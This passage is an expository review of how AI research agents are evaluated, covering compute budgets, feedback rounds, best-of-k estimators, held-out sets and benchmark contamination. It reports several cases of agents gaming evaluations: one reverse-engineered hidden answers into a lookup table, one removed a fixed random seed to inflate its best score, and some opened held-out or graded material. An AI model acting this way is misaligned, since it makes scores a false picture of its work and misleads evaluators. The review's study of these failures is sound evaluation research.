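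Finding where the curve flattens takes a lot of computation. The full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* covers 107 tasks with five runs each and up to 50 million tokens per run, so testing one model can take as many as 27 billion tokens. Statistical fits to 20 runs cut off at a million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. This method uses less computation, but it is of limited use for finding a ceiling because it is hard to predict from older models' performance which tasks newer models will solve.

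More tokens do not always help an agent find a better approach. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve language models through further training. One version of the agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the basic version. The extra tokens led to clear gains on school mathematics and simple programming, mostly early in the run. On competition mathematics, the agent used them to refine its initial strategy when it needed a different one. A scientific agent that has chosen the wrong approximation could waste a larger budget in the same way.

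### The best agent at a given price

The ranking of agents can depend on how much each may spend, even in a benchmark with no human participants. *FrontierCS 2* contains 48 computer science tasks. In most of them, an agent must rebuild a paper's deleted contribution and outperform the original code. Each run lasts up to five hours. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, the highest rate of the 12 agents. It also leads at the largest cost limits on an index that combines passes with score margins. At the smallest limits, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, leads on that index. But its recorded costs are minimum estimates, so its lead depends on how one prices its tokens.

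The researchers applied each cost limit to finished runs by checking which had ended before the limit, rather than rerunning the agents. A run still in progress at the limit counted as having submitted nothing, even if the agent already had a program that would have passed. This favours agents that stop early, and an agent told it had only a few dollars could have submitted its best program sooner. TasteVal penalises unfinished runs less, because it keeps the best submission made before the cutoff. Measuring how well an agent plans for a small budget would require new runs under each limit.

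Which agent a research group should choose may depend on how many attempts per task it can afford. In *FrontierCS 2*, GPT-6.1 Sol passes less often than GPT-6 Astra but costs far less per run on average. A group that can recognise a good result might do better to buy several attempts with Sol.

### Protein design with unmatched budgets

Some of the most impressive comparisons with people do not match budgets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing some drugs. The models ran specialised design programs without scientific guidance after the initial prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and tested them in the laboratory to measure the hit rate, which is the share of designs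 that bind to the target.

| Mode | Time | H100 hours allowed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many targets in one session, Opus 4.8 | 48 hours | 12,500 per session | 22.6% |
| Many targets in one session, Mythos Preview | 48 hours | 12,500 per session | 26.7% |
| One target at a time, Mythos Preview | 24 hours | 2,500 per target | 35.1% |

Anthropic ran the one-target mode to see whether concentrating on a single target would improve the results, but this mode also allowed more computation per target. It gave each target 2,500 processor hours, while a session with many targets covered at least 13 and so had fewer than 1,000 hours for each. The two modes also covered slightly different sets of targets. The rise from 26.7% to 35.1% could therefore come from the narrower focus, the extra computation or the difference in targets.

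The time limits are a poor guide to the resources involved. Using 2,500 processor hours in one day takes about 104 processors running at once, and a person with a single H100 would need more than three months to do the same computation. At $2.50 per processor hour, the computation would cost $6,250 per target. The models also had no token limit and started with a protein design prompt of about 30,000 tokens, which gave them a good deal of written advice.

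Anthropic compares the results with competitions that Adaptyv Bio held. On one target, a protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, against 3.7% of human entrants' designs. That is about 12 binders from the 30 designs requested per target, against nine from the competition's 245 entries. Mythos Preview's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the winning entry. The entrants did not have to keep to Mythos Preview's computing budget, and Anthropic's announcement does not say how much computing they used.

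The gap in hit rates is too large to be luck, but it does not measure how much better Claude is at designing proteins. More processor time lets a designer generate more candidates and discard weak ones before laboratory tests, which should raise a person's hit rate too. Entrants who wanted to win with a single design may also have taken risks with the rest. The result still matters to a company that can afford the processors, because Claude did in a day or two what Anthropic says can take a specialist weeks. To compare skill, the evaluators could give specialists the same 2,500 processor hours per target, or limit Claude to what a typical entrant used.

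## Repeated rounds of feedback and repeated runs

An agent with twelve hours for a task can use them for one long attempt or six short ones. In the long attempt, it works in rounds of submitting a candidate, reading the feedback and revising, and it keeps its files and notes throughout. The six short attempts are separate runs, each starting from the original instruction with no memory of the others. Progress over rounds can show whether the agent learns from feedback, and the spread between runs shows how much of its score is luck. Rounds and runs are easy to confuse because the best score so far can only rise in both cases.

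SimulCost gives the agent either a single guess or up to ten tries with feedback. The second mode adds both attempts and feedback, so its higher success rate does not show how much the feedback contributed.

### What feedback contains and how many rounds there are

A single score shows whether the last change helped, but not why. An error message points to a particular fault, and the full output of a simulation lets the agent look for physical mistakes itself. Some graders return a score for each part of the work. In one task from *EdgeBench*, the agent has to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational-wave detection. The judge scores five components, one of which, the speed and separation of the two black holes, carries 30% of the weight. When GPT-5.5's broad changes stopped helping, it used the component scores to choose this part to work on. It calibrated its model of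 the black holes, and the score for that component rose from 64.2 to 89.0. This accounts for nearly all of the rise in its total score from 52.3 to 59.7, the largest jump of the run.

Feedback can also reveal the answers. While building a task on the flow of fluid behind a cylinder, the ByteDance researchers found that an agent had treated the error on each hidden case as an equation and worked out the answers over more than 400 submissions. Its lookup table scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that used a physical model scored 0.165. The researchers revised or dropped the tasks with such problems, made some feedback less detailed and limited the number of submissions.

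Evaluators can fix the number of rounds in advance, as Lamb did at four and later at twelve, or set only a maximum, as *SimulCost* does. They can also combine a time limit with a required wait between submissions. The 36-minute wait in the gravity inversion task allows about twenty rounds in twelve hours, whereas a two-minute wait let GPT-5.5 make 224 submissions in the gravitational-wave task. In physical experiments, the process itself may set the limit, as when a greenhouse crop takes six months and so allows only two rounds a year.

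### How scores rise over twelve hours

The 134 tasks in *EdgeBench* include 39 in science and machine learning, and the rest range from software engineering to games. Recorded human effort averages 57 hours per task. Five models each worked on every task in three twelve-hour runs. The harness also scored a snapshot of the agent's files at fixed intervals, without showing the agent the result, so the researchers could follow progress between submissions. The table gives the best score so far (out of 100), averaged over all tasks, and the points gained in three periods that each doubled the time spent.

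| Model | Score at 2 h | Gain, 2 to 4 h | Gain, 4 to 8 h | Gain, 6 to 12 h | Score at 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 31.0 |

Every model made most of its progress early. Claude Opus 4.8 reached three-quarters of its final score after two hours and gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours.

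However, a curve can look flat without being near a limit. If every doubling of the time adds the same number of points, progress per hour keeps falling but never stops. GLM-5.1's gain per doubling was nearly constant, so it would probably have kept improving at much the same rate per doubling for at least a while longer. Opus 4.8's gains shrank by half, which is some sign that it was approaching a limit.

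The researchers' S-shaped curve fits these averages closely, but it is weak evidence of where scores will level off. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the researchers' curve, and curves that agree over twelve hours can level off at different heights. Short forecasts are more reliable, since curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores over the remaining 5.5 with a typical error of less than one point.

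Progress is also smooth only on average, and on a single task it often consists of long plateaus and sudden jumps. In the gravitational-wave task, only 27 of the 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. An evaluator who stopped that run after four hours would have recorded a plateau at 52.3, just before the largest jump, whereas the full run ended at 67.0.

Newer models improve more with each round of feedback. On 18 tasks where all models start from similar scores, the average gain in the first two hours was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Later models improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions, and more frequent submissions do not explain the trend.

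### Success in at least one of several runs

Separate runs are needed to measure how much a result depends on luck. In Lamb's study, Claude Opus 5.5 made ten separate four-round searches for a rain formula, and two of them beat the retuned published scheme, a success rate of 20% per search. For someone who can run four searches, the chance that at least one succeeds is more useful.

The usual estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in k runs is

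1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. Ten runs contain 210 different groups of four, and 70 of these consist only of failures, so the estimate is 1 − 70/210, or 67%.

Putting the 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ gives 59%. Chen and colleagues show that this calculation gives too low a figure on average, because it treats a rate measured on a few runs as if it were exact.

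Neither formula makes up for a small sample. With two successes in ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, which puts the chance of at least one success in four runs between 10% and 96%. Chen and colleagues generated 200 answers per problem to estimate the chance of at least one correct answer in up to 100. Many agent benchmarks have only three runs per task and report the best of three, so the formula can give only 0 or 1 for each task. An average over dozens of tasks may still be informative, but a single task's result is not. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each run of a task, there is a 25% chance that all three runs will succeed or all three will fail.

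For tasks with graded scores, *EdgeBench* uses an extension of the same idea, which averages the highest score over all possible groups of k runs. Suppose three runs score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5. The best scores in the three possible pairs are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, so the expected best of two is 0.7.

Evaluators have to make the estimate for each task and then average the results, because tasks differ in difficulty. If all the worlds in DiscoverPhysics had been equally hard, the best agent's success rate of 26.4% in one attempt would have risen to about 78% in five. It actually succeeded on half the worlds, which means that it failed on some far more consistently than on others.

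### Mean, best and single scores

A single run gives only one outcome. The mean of several runs estimates what a research group should expect if it runs the agent once and uses the result. The best of k runs is relevant to a group that can pay for k runs and tell which result is best.

That last condition is hard to meet. Chen and colleagues tested a model that solved 37.7% of a set of short programming problems when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 100 answers to each, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. But when they picked the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, only 44.5% of the picks were correct. A modeller who can test each candidate against spare observations may get close to the higher figure, but one who projects a future climate has no such observations and should expect much less.

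Counting only the best result also rewards variability. In a task based on the game NetHack, an agent took advantage of this by removing a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Across 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484.

Li and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. They ran seven models three times on each of AutoLab's 36 AI research and engineering tasks, for 756 runs in all.

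| Model | Mean of three runs | Best of three runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.051 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.142 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.102 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 0.166 |

The first and last models differ by 0.237 on the mean but only 0.122 on the best of three. Li and colleagues conclude that reliability separates these models more than peak performance does. The gap may narrow partly because scores are capped at 1, which leaves high-scoring models less room to improve.

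In the overall ranking, only GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 change places. The changes are larger within categories. On the seven model development tasks, Kimi moves from sixth to third and DeepSeek from last to fourth. On the four GPU programming tasks, GPT-5.5 overtakes Opus. With so few tasks and three runs each, luck could easily produce changes of this size.

The choice of measure can also change which model is the better buy. One run of Opus 4.7 cost about $90 per task and scored 0.739 on average. Three runs of GPT-5.5 cost about $50, and the best of them scored 0.772. GPT-5.5 was the better buy for a group that can score the results itself, but a group that had to pick one of the three runs without scoring them could expect only 0.663.

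### One long run or several fresh starts

A score that rises over k rounds does not prove that feedback helped, because the best score from k independent attempts would also rise with k. The fair control is to use the same budget on independent attempts and keep the best one.

*EdgeBench* includes this control for Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous twelve-hour run reached an average of 43.0, against 36.1 for the best of six two-hour runs. On these tasks, the agent evidently benefited from its earlier work in a way that extra runs could not replace. However, the size of the advantage depends on how the evaluators divide the time. The agent has to read the materials and build a first working version in each run, so three four-hour runs might have come closer to the continuous run's score.

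The same number of attempts can cost different amounts. Lamb's study compared four single attempts with one search of four rounds. At the study's list prices, the single attempts cost about twice as much as the search for Claude Opus 5.5 ($2.22 against $1.02), but half as much for Gemini 4 Argon ($0.11 against $0.22).

Whether feedback beats resampling depends largely on how likely a fresh attempt is to succeed. If each attempt has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 88%, so feedback can add little. With a 1% chance per attempt, that figure is only 6%, and the agent needs progress that carries over from one round to the next. Fresh attempts at long modelling tasks are often unlikely to succeed, because an agent can't correct the physics of a simulation until it has one that runs. The chance is often higher for questions with short answers, which may be why splitting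 the token budget helped so much on Humanity's Last Exam in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues.

The agent carries over both its program and its memory of how it got there. To separate the effects of the two, Li and colleagues made a copy about halfway through a run that kept the program but erased the agent's conversation, notes and code comments. They then compared the next version of the program produced by the original and by the copy, on 32 tasks. Memory raised the average score of that version for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 for Opus 4.7 and 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, and lowered it by 0.013 for Kimi.

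The individual cases show why memory can help or hurt. GPT-5.5 had already found that one sorting method performed poorly, but its copy without memory immediately tried that method again. DeepSeek had given up on a strong algorithm because its first version was slow. Its copy without memory tried the algorithm again, got it right and overtook the original.

An agent that is stuck on a bad idea might therefore benefit from a fresh start that keeps the files. *EdgeBench* tested a similar arrangement, in which a new session takes over the same workspace and a file of progress notes at least every two hours. GPT-5.5's average score on 14 tasks rose from 42.6 to 43.4, a difference too small to rule out chance. The notes may also have passed on mistaken conclusions that a fresh start would otherwise remove.

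### Feedback that arrives but changes nothing

Feedback can't help an agent that has planned its work so that nothing it does depends on the feedback. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) reports this in a simulated greenhouse with four compartments. An agent has one year to find good settings for temperature, carbon dioxide, light and ventilation. A crop occupies a compartment for 180 days unless the agent destroys it. At the end, the agent recommends one set of settings, and the evaluators compute the profit those settings would earn in three other years of weather.

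The experiment isolates the value of reading sensors while the crops grow. After the agent has made its first plantings, the campaign splits into two branches. The agent can take these readings in one branch, but in the other it sees only the totals for each finished crop. Three low-cost models each ran two such campaigns on 48 sites with different hidden conditions. Ding and Feng also tested a Bayesian optimisation method that started from a standard grower's settings. The table gives the average profit in euros per square metre.

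| Method | Starting settings | After a year, totals only | After a year, totals and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 30.38 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 29.24 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.31 | 28.02 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 34.34 | 33.62 |

Every method did slightly worse with access to the sensors, though none of the differences is statistically significant. One reason is that in 94–100% of the campaigns with sensors, the models planted one batch, waited for all of it to finish and only then planted a second, which reduced the year to two rounds. They read the sensors about six to eight times before the second planting, but the readings could not change what they planted. The rules allow up to 16 crops and permit planting until day 183, so an agent could have kept a compartment free and filled it mid-season based on the readings.

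This schedule may not have hurt their results much. The Bayesian method did plant two compartments mid-season, using a forecast based on the sensors, and gained nothing from it either. The totals of the finished crops apparently contained most of the useful information. The models' final settings were also better on average than their starting ones, though with sensors the gain was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. So although these agents did not use mid-season feedback, the test doesn't show that they can't learn from experiments.

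Stronger models might plan the year differently. The models tested cost less than eight cents per campaign, and two of them did little or no reasoning before answering. The gap between them and the Bayesian method is also partly due to that method starting with the grower's settings, which the models had to guess. Ding and Feng suggest giving agents the same starting point, or a scheduler that staggers the plantings. A task with staggered plantings and early readings that predict the harvest well would show whether agents can use such feedback when it arrives in time.

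## Held-out test cases and what they protect against

SlowLab scored the agent's final greenhouse settings on weather from years other than the year of the experiments. Otherwise, an agent could have scored well with settings that happened to suit that year. Held-out cases are the usual protection against this kind of luck. They can also stop an agent from getting the answer without doing the work, but only if the answers are unpublished and the agent can't access them.

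### What each set of cases is for

When a task involves fitting a model, evaluators often add training cases to the development and held-out cases. The agent fits the model's coefficients to the training cases. It compares versions of the model on the development cases, because a version with more coefficients nearly always fits the training cases better, even if it predicts new cases less accurately.

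Some tasks let the agent decide how to divide the data between training and development. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes 210 research tasks that language models built from published papers in 18 fields. In one task, the agent must estimate the state of a simulated weather system from noisy observations of half its variables. It can test its method on 160 development cases, and the final score comes from 324 held-out ones.

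The split is meant to answer three threats:

- The agent may fit the development score, keeping changes that help on those particular cases and nowhere else.
- It may recall a published answer from its training data, or find one on the web.
- It may find the answers in its workspace, for example in a grading file or the log of an earlier run.

### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose an agent writes 12 equally good candidate models. Each measured score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, whose typical size is the standard error. The agent keeps the candidate with the highest score, which is on average 1.6 standard errors above the true value. The table shows how this overstatement grows with the number of candidates. Its last two columns assume candidates that solve 70% of cases.

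| Candidates | Overstatement (standard errors) | With 100 cases (points) | With 1,000 cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.5 | 3.6 |

An agent that tries 100 candidates on 100 cases would thus report about 81% for a model that solves 70%. Using ten times as many cases removes about two-thirds of the error.

Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the best score more trustworthy. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this situation. Leaving out errors that all candidates share, it amounts to

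overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the standard error, s the spread of true quality among the candidates, and κ the number in the table's second column. If s is zero, the overstatement is κ × e, as before. If s equals e, the best of 12 looks 1.15 standard errors better than it is, and half of its apparent lead over the average candidate is real.

Testing every candidate on the same cases also helps, because an unusually hard case lowers all the scores together and so has less effect on which candidate wins. Lamb ran all 100 rain formulas on the same 100 held-out simulations, so luck probably inflated the best formula's score by less than 2.5 standard errors. Scoring the winner once on new cases removes this inflation.

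### When a held-out set becomes a development set

A held-out set gives this protection only while its scores have no influence on what the agent does next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly it can fail otherwise. The experiment used random data with random yes-or-no labels, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The training and held-out sets each had 10,000 rows and 10,000 variables. A simulated analyst chose 500 variables that happened to correlate slightly with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier, which was over 63% accurate on the held-out set.

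With 10,000 rows, the standard error is half a percentage point, so even the best of 10,000 independent useless classifiers would score only about 52%. The rest of the analyst's score came from combining hundreds of tiny coincidences, each of which they had checked against the held-out set. An agent that submits hundreds of versions and keeps whatever raises the score can overfit the held-out set in much the same way without intending to.

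Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round, the model wrote four new versions and kept the best if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of cases. With 16 cases, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on separate held-out cases. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In another test, the starting instruction was already competent. The average reported gains with 16 cases were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

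Some benchmarks show agents their scores during a run. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), which has agents build models of the El Niño climate cycle, compares related benchmarks on this point. MLE-bench hides the scores, while *EdgeBench* shows them, for example in its gravity task.

Reusing the same cases can also be fairly harmless. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let Claude models improve machine-learning systems on eight datasets, for up to several hundred iterations each. Scores on the reused cases stayed close to scores on held-out ones throughout. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of good strategies. A 32-token description of a strategy is too short to record the quirks of thousands of cases, yet a fresh agent that received only this description, and never saw the reused cases, came close to the original result or beat it at 38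 of 41 checkpoints.

The reused sets in that study were large, with at least 5,000 examples, and the agent could not see the examples. When the researchers gave agents direct access to them and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs", the agents scored more than 10% better on those examples than on the held-out ones at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This test was deliberately harsh, since for several tasks the researchers had also made the reused set smaller or added wrong labels.

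Evaluators can limit the damage by giving less feedback. Bertran and colleagues also tried telling the agent only whether each submission beat its previous best, and it did as well as with numerical scores. If an agent makes 50 submissions and seven of them are improvements, it can have received one of only about 14 million possible sequences of answers. This puts a limit on how far its score can be from the truth:

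maximum gap = √[ln(2N/δ) / 2n]

where N is the number of possible sequences, n the number of cases and δ the accepted risk of being wrong (here 0.05 divided by seven). With 5,000 cases the maximum gap is 4.7 points. With 100 cases, as in Lamb's study, it would be 33 points, which is no useful guarantee. The formula covers the worst case, and the gaps that Bertran and colleagues observed were below two points, but scientific benchmarks with a few hundred cases cannot count on the same safety.

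### The same conditions or new ones

A held-out test set can miss the behaviour that matters even if nobody has reused it. In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) had an agent train a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms in a single layer of copper indium thiophosphate. This material is ferroelectric, meaning that a field can reverse its electric polarisation. The reversal happens when copper atoms jump from one side of the layer to the other. The agent had to generate its own data with an existing model, train a new model on that data, and continue until the force error on a held-out test set fell below 0.10 electronvolts per ångström.

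In its first attempt, the agent ran simulations of one picosecond (a trillionth of a second) at five temperatures. The new model's error was 0.082, so the agent stopped at once. But no copper atom had jumped in any simulation. The jumps need about ten picoseconds or more, and the test set came from an equally short simulation. The low error showed that the model could predict atoms vibrating in place, but not whether it could predict switching, which was its purpose.

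For the second attempt, the researchers required simulations of at least 20 picoseconds and gave the agent a paper on the method. At 500 kelvin, copper atoms were now on the far side of the layer in 38% of the recorded positions. The error rose to 0.103 because the test set now contained the difficult cases, and two more rounds of training reduced it to 0.098. Zhang and Yakobson consider the second model a success, even though its error is higher than the first model's. Testing the first model on the second test set would show how much it had missed. The agent also checked the error on this test set after each round and stopped training as soon as it met the threshold, so the test set had partly become a development set.

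A test on new cases from the same conditions shows whether the agent has overfitted its model to the development cases. A test under new conditions shows whether the model still works when the temperature, terrain or climate changes. Suppose a model has an error of 10 on its development cases, 12 on new cases from the same conditions and 20 under new conditions. The rise from 10 to 12 comes from overfitting, and the rise from 12 to 20 comes from the change of conditions. An evaluator with only the first and last figures could not tell how much of the increase came from each.

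Wang and colleagues require the test set in every RSI-Forge task to cover new conditions that differ from the development set in a documented way, so a random split of the same data is not allowed. The held-out cases use different simulation settings in the weather task and different kinds of terrain in a walking-robot task. This is a more demanding test than Lamb's, where the held-out clouds came from the same grid of starting conditions. New conditions can be harder for every method, so a poor score is easier to interpret if the baseline and the expert reference were scored on the same cases. In the weather task, the starting solution had an error of 1.786 on the held-out cases, and a reproduction of the paper's method had an error of 1.390.

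### Gains smaller than the measurement error

RSI-Forge also provides evidence on how agents treat noise. Four models each had three sessions of up to an hour on 120 of the tasks, and passed their code and notes from one session to the next. In the 139 sessions whose logs recorded standard errors, 73% of the improvements that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted were smaller than the standard error of the new score, compared with 44% for Claude Opus 5.

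These gains may have been real. An agent usually tests the old and new versions on the same cases, so the difference between their scores is less noisy than either score. Accepting small gains may also be a reasonable strategy. When Hu and Tang required a statistically significant gain before keeping a rewrite, the final results on one task were 7.4 and 12.3 points worse for the two models they tested, because the rule rejected many real improvements. It is a mistake, though, to report the sum of the accepted gains as progress.

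Relying only on the development score is a clearer weakness. Wang and colleagues had language models label what agents did in a sample of 30 sessions per model. One label covered agents that adjusted one parameter after another and treated any rise in the development score as an improvement. Opus 5, the original labeller, applied it to 80% of Haiku's sessions and 3% of its own, and three other models applied it to 63% and 0%. No person checked the labels, but because the other models also produced a large gap, bias in Opus 5's labelling is unlikely to explain the difference. Haiku also had a much lower median score on the held-out cases, 0.33 against 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a target set for each task. Haiku is a weaker model in general, so the habit may not be the cause.

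After the sessions, the evaluators also scored every saved version on the held-out cases, without telling the agents. Some agents had submitted a version that scored worse than one they had saved earlier. An agent that chooses by a noisy development score will sometimes make this mistake, which lowers its final score.

With a simulator, evaluators can remove all noise from the final score. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes such a task from ARIA, a British research funding agency. The agent mixes 40 imaginary compounds to make the best possible material. Each experiment returns noisy measurements, but the final score uses the simulator's exact values. A lucky measurement can mislead the agent into choosing a poor material, but it cannot raise the final score.

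### Answers in memory, on the web and in the workspace

Recall is hardest to rule out when the tasks come from published papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such papers are very likely to be in the models' training data. Holding cases back does not help if the model was trained on the results. Recall can help a research group when the agent recalls the best published method, but a score that depends on recalling the answer does not predict how the agent will do on an unsolved problem.

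One check for memorised answers is to compare performance on tasks from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, reports no systematic advantage on the older tasks after allowing for difficulty. This is somewhat reassuring, although the comparison can miss a modest advantage if each group contains few tasks. The agents also had to write and run code to support their conclusions, which makes a remembered result less useful on its own.

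Web access creates the same problem during the run. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of it: search results that reveal which benchmark a question belongs to, pages with the source material for the question, and pages with both the question and its answer. Wang and colleagues avoided this by blocking all of their agents' network connections except the one to the model.

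In RSI-Forge, the grading program loads the test data into memory and deletes the files before it runs the agent's code, but in some tasks the agent could still reach other grading material. In 22 of 480 series of sessions, the records show an agent opening held-out material or the graded record of another run. Excluding these series changed no model's median score by more than 0.006, so the leaks hardly affected the comparison between models. They could matter more for a single task. In four of the 68 tasks where an agent beat the reproduced paper, at least one successful session came from one of these series.

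ARIA's evaluators had a similar problem with another test, in which agents explore five virtual worlds and try to work out each world's invented laws. In early runs, where old logs or shared folders were visible, some agents looked for records of earlier attempts instead of relying on new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence and nothing in the set-up prevented it. But the test then measures how well agents search for earlier results rather than how well they discover the laws. It also makes runs depend on one another, while the usual calculations of an average or a best of three assume independence. The evaluators therefore isolated each run.

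Some researchers rely on instructions instead. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids agents to read files in other workspaces that may be used for the same task. Evaluators have to read the logs to find out whether the agents complied. Isolation doesn't depend on the agents' compliance, though RSI-Forge shows that it can have gaps.

### The costs of secrecy and how to reduce them

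A secret test is hard for outsiders to check. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) withholds the details of its virtual worlds to keep them out of future training data. In three of the five worlds, there were laws that no model found. Readers cannot tell whether those laws were just difficult to find or impossible to find with the available instruments, in which case the test has a false ceiling. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues release their tasks on request, since anyone with the held-out cases and the grading key could score well without solving anything.

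Private sets also tend to be small, because specialists have to produce them. With 64 cases and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about six points, so two agents that differ by five points are hard to rank. A small set can still correct a large bias. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each run on 64 cases that had not been used in the selection. This removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred cases.

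When a simulator can generate new test cases, using them solves several of these problems. Evaluators can publish the program that generates the cases for outsiders to inspect, and keep only the random seeds secret until after the test. They can generate as many cases as they have the computing resources to run, and replace them for the next test. But the cases are only as varied as the program allows, and an agent that learns patterns specific to the program may do worse on real data.

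Language models can also generate whole tasks. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes scientific tasks, has agents attempt them and revises the tasks to close the shortcuts the agents found. This keeps a benchmark difficult as models improve, but tasks revised against one agent's weaknesses may put that agent at an unfair disadvantage. Rowstron and Chadha raise the opposite worry, that a test may be easier for models to pass if models helped to build it.

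Unpublished measurements protect against recall without depending on a simulator. Dyno Therapeutics uses unpublished biological sequences for this reason, and *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) combines public datasets with private ones from its contributors' laboratories. The supply of such data is limited, and the protection ends when the laboratory publishes them. Evaluators could release each set after a fixed period and replace it with a new one, so that others can check the old results.

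Evaluators can also try several metrics, prompts or time limits and report the most striking result, and none of these measures prevents that. Preregistration addresses this by fixing the design and analysis before the results are known, as Ding and Feng did for SlowLab. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, repeated selection seemed to make the instructions worse on one task. They wrote down this hypothesis before testing it again with eight new runs instead of three. Four runs ended worse than they began and four did not. The average loss was 0.6 points, which chance could easily explain.

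## Why agents stop where they do

A held-out score shows how good an agent's final model is, but not what kept it from being better. In 2026, several research groups examined failed and stalled runs to find out. They blamed the choice of method, a lack of ideas specific to the problem, dependence on instructions, faulty execution and poorly chosen experiments. Much of this evidence consists of labels assigned after the runs ended. Some of these explanations look weaker when researchers change the supposed cause and rerun the agent.

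### The wrong method, or too little time

The largest set of labels comes from *NatureBench*, which classified 900 runs, one by each of ten agents on each of 90 tasks. Each run lasted up to four hours, with one graphics processor if the task needed it. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the published result on fewer than half of the tasks. Across all ten agents, 32.2% of runs matched it. The table shows the causes *NatureBench* assigned to the other runs.

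| Assigned cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong method | 45.1% |
| Other faults in the method | 16.0% |
| Too little compute or time | 24.4% |
| Other faults in execution | 4.3% |
| Poor strategy | 7.0% |
| Misunderstanding the task | 3.1% |

In successful runs, agents usually turned the scientific problem into a standard machine-learning problem. In 45.5% of these runs, the agent trained a model to predict the answer from examples. Only 8.3% succeeded through a method based on reasoning about the science.

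Two other results from the same study suggest that choosing the right method would help agents much less than the 45.1% figure implies. If the right method made every run with this label succeed, the share of runs that match the paper would rise from 32% to 63%. But runs that used the same broad family of methods as the paper matched its result 37.7% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the others. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the paper and told it to reproduce the method, it succeeded on 30 of the 90 tasks, even with scores up to 5% worse than the published one counted as successes. The same model matched or beat the published score on 33 tasks when it had to find its own method.

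The reproduction runs handicapped the agent by making it follow the paper even if it had a better idea. Still, knowing the right method was clearly not enough. The time limit may also explain some of the "wrong method" labels. If the best method needs two days of training, an agent with four hours has to choose a weaker one, and an annotator may then attribute the failure to that choice. Running the same tasks with a much longer limit would show how often this happens.

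The ten agents also did worse in broadly the same fields. They matched the published result in 37.5% of runs in protein biology but only 17.9% in biomedical modelling. This shared pattern suggests that much of the difference between fields comes from the tasks, or from how strong the published results are.

### Standard techniques and early narrowing

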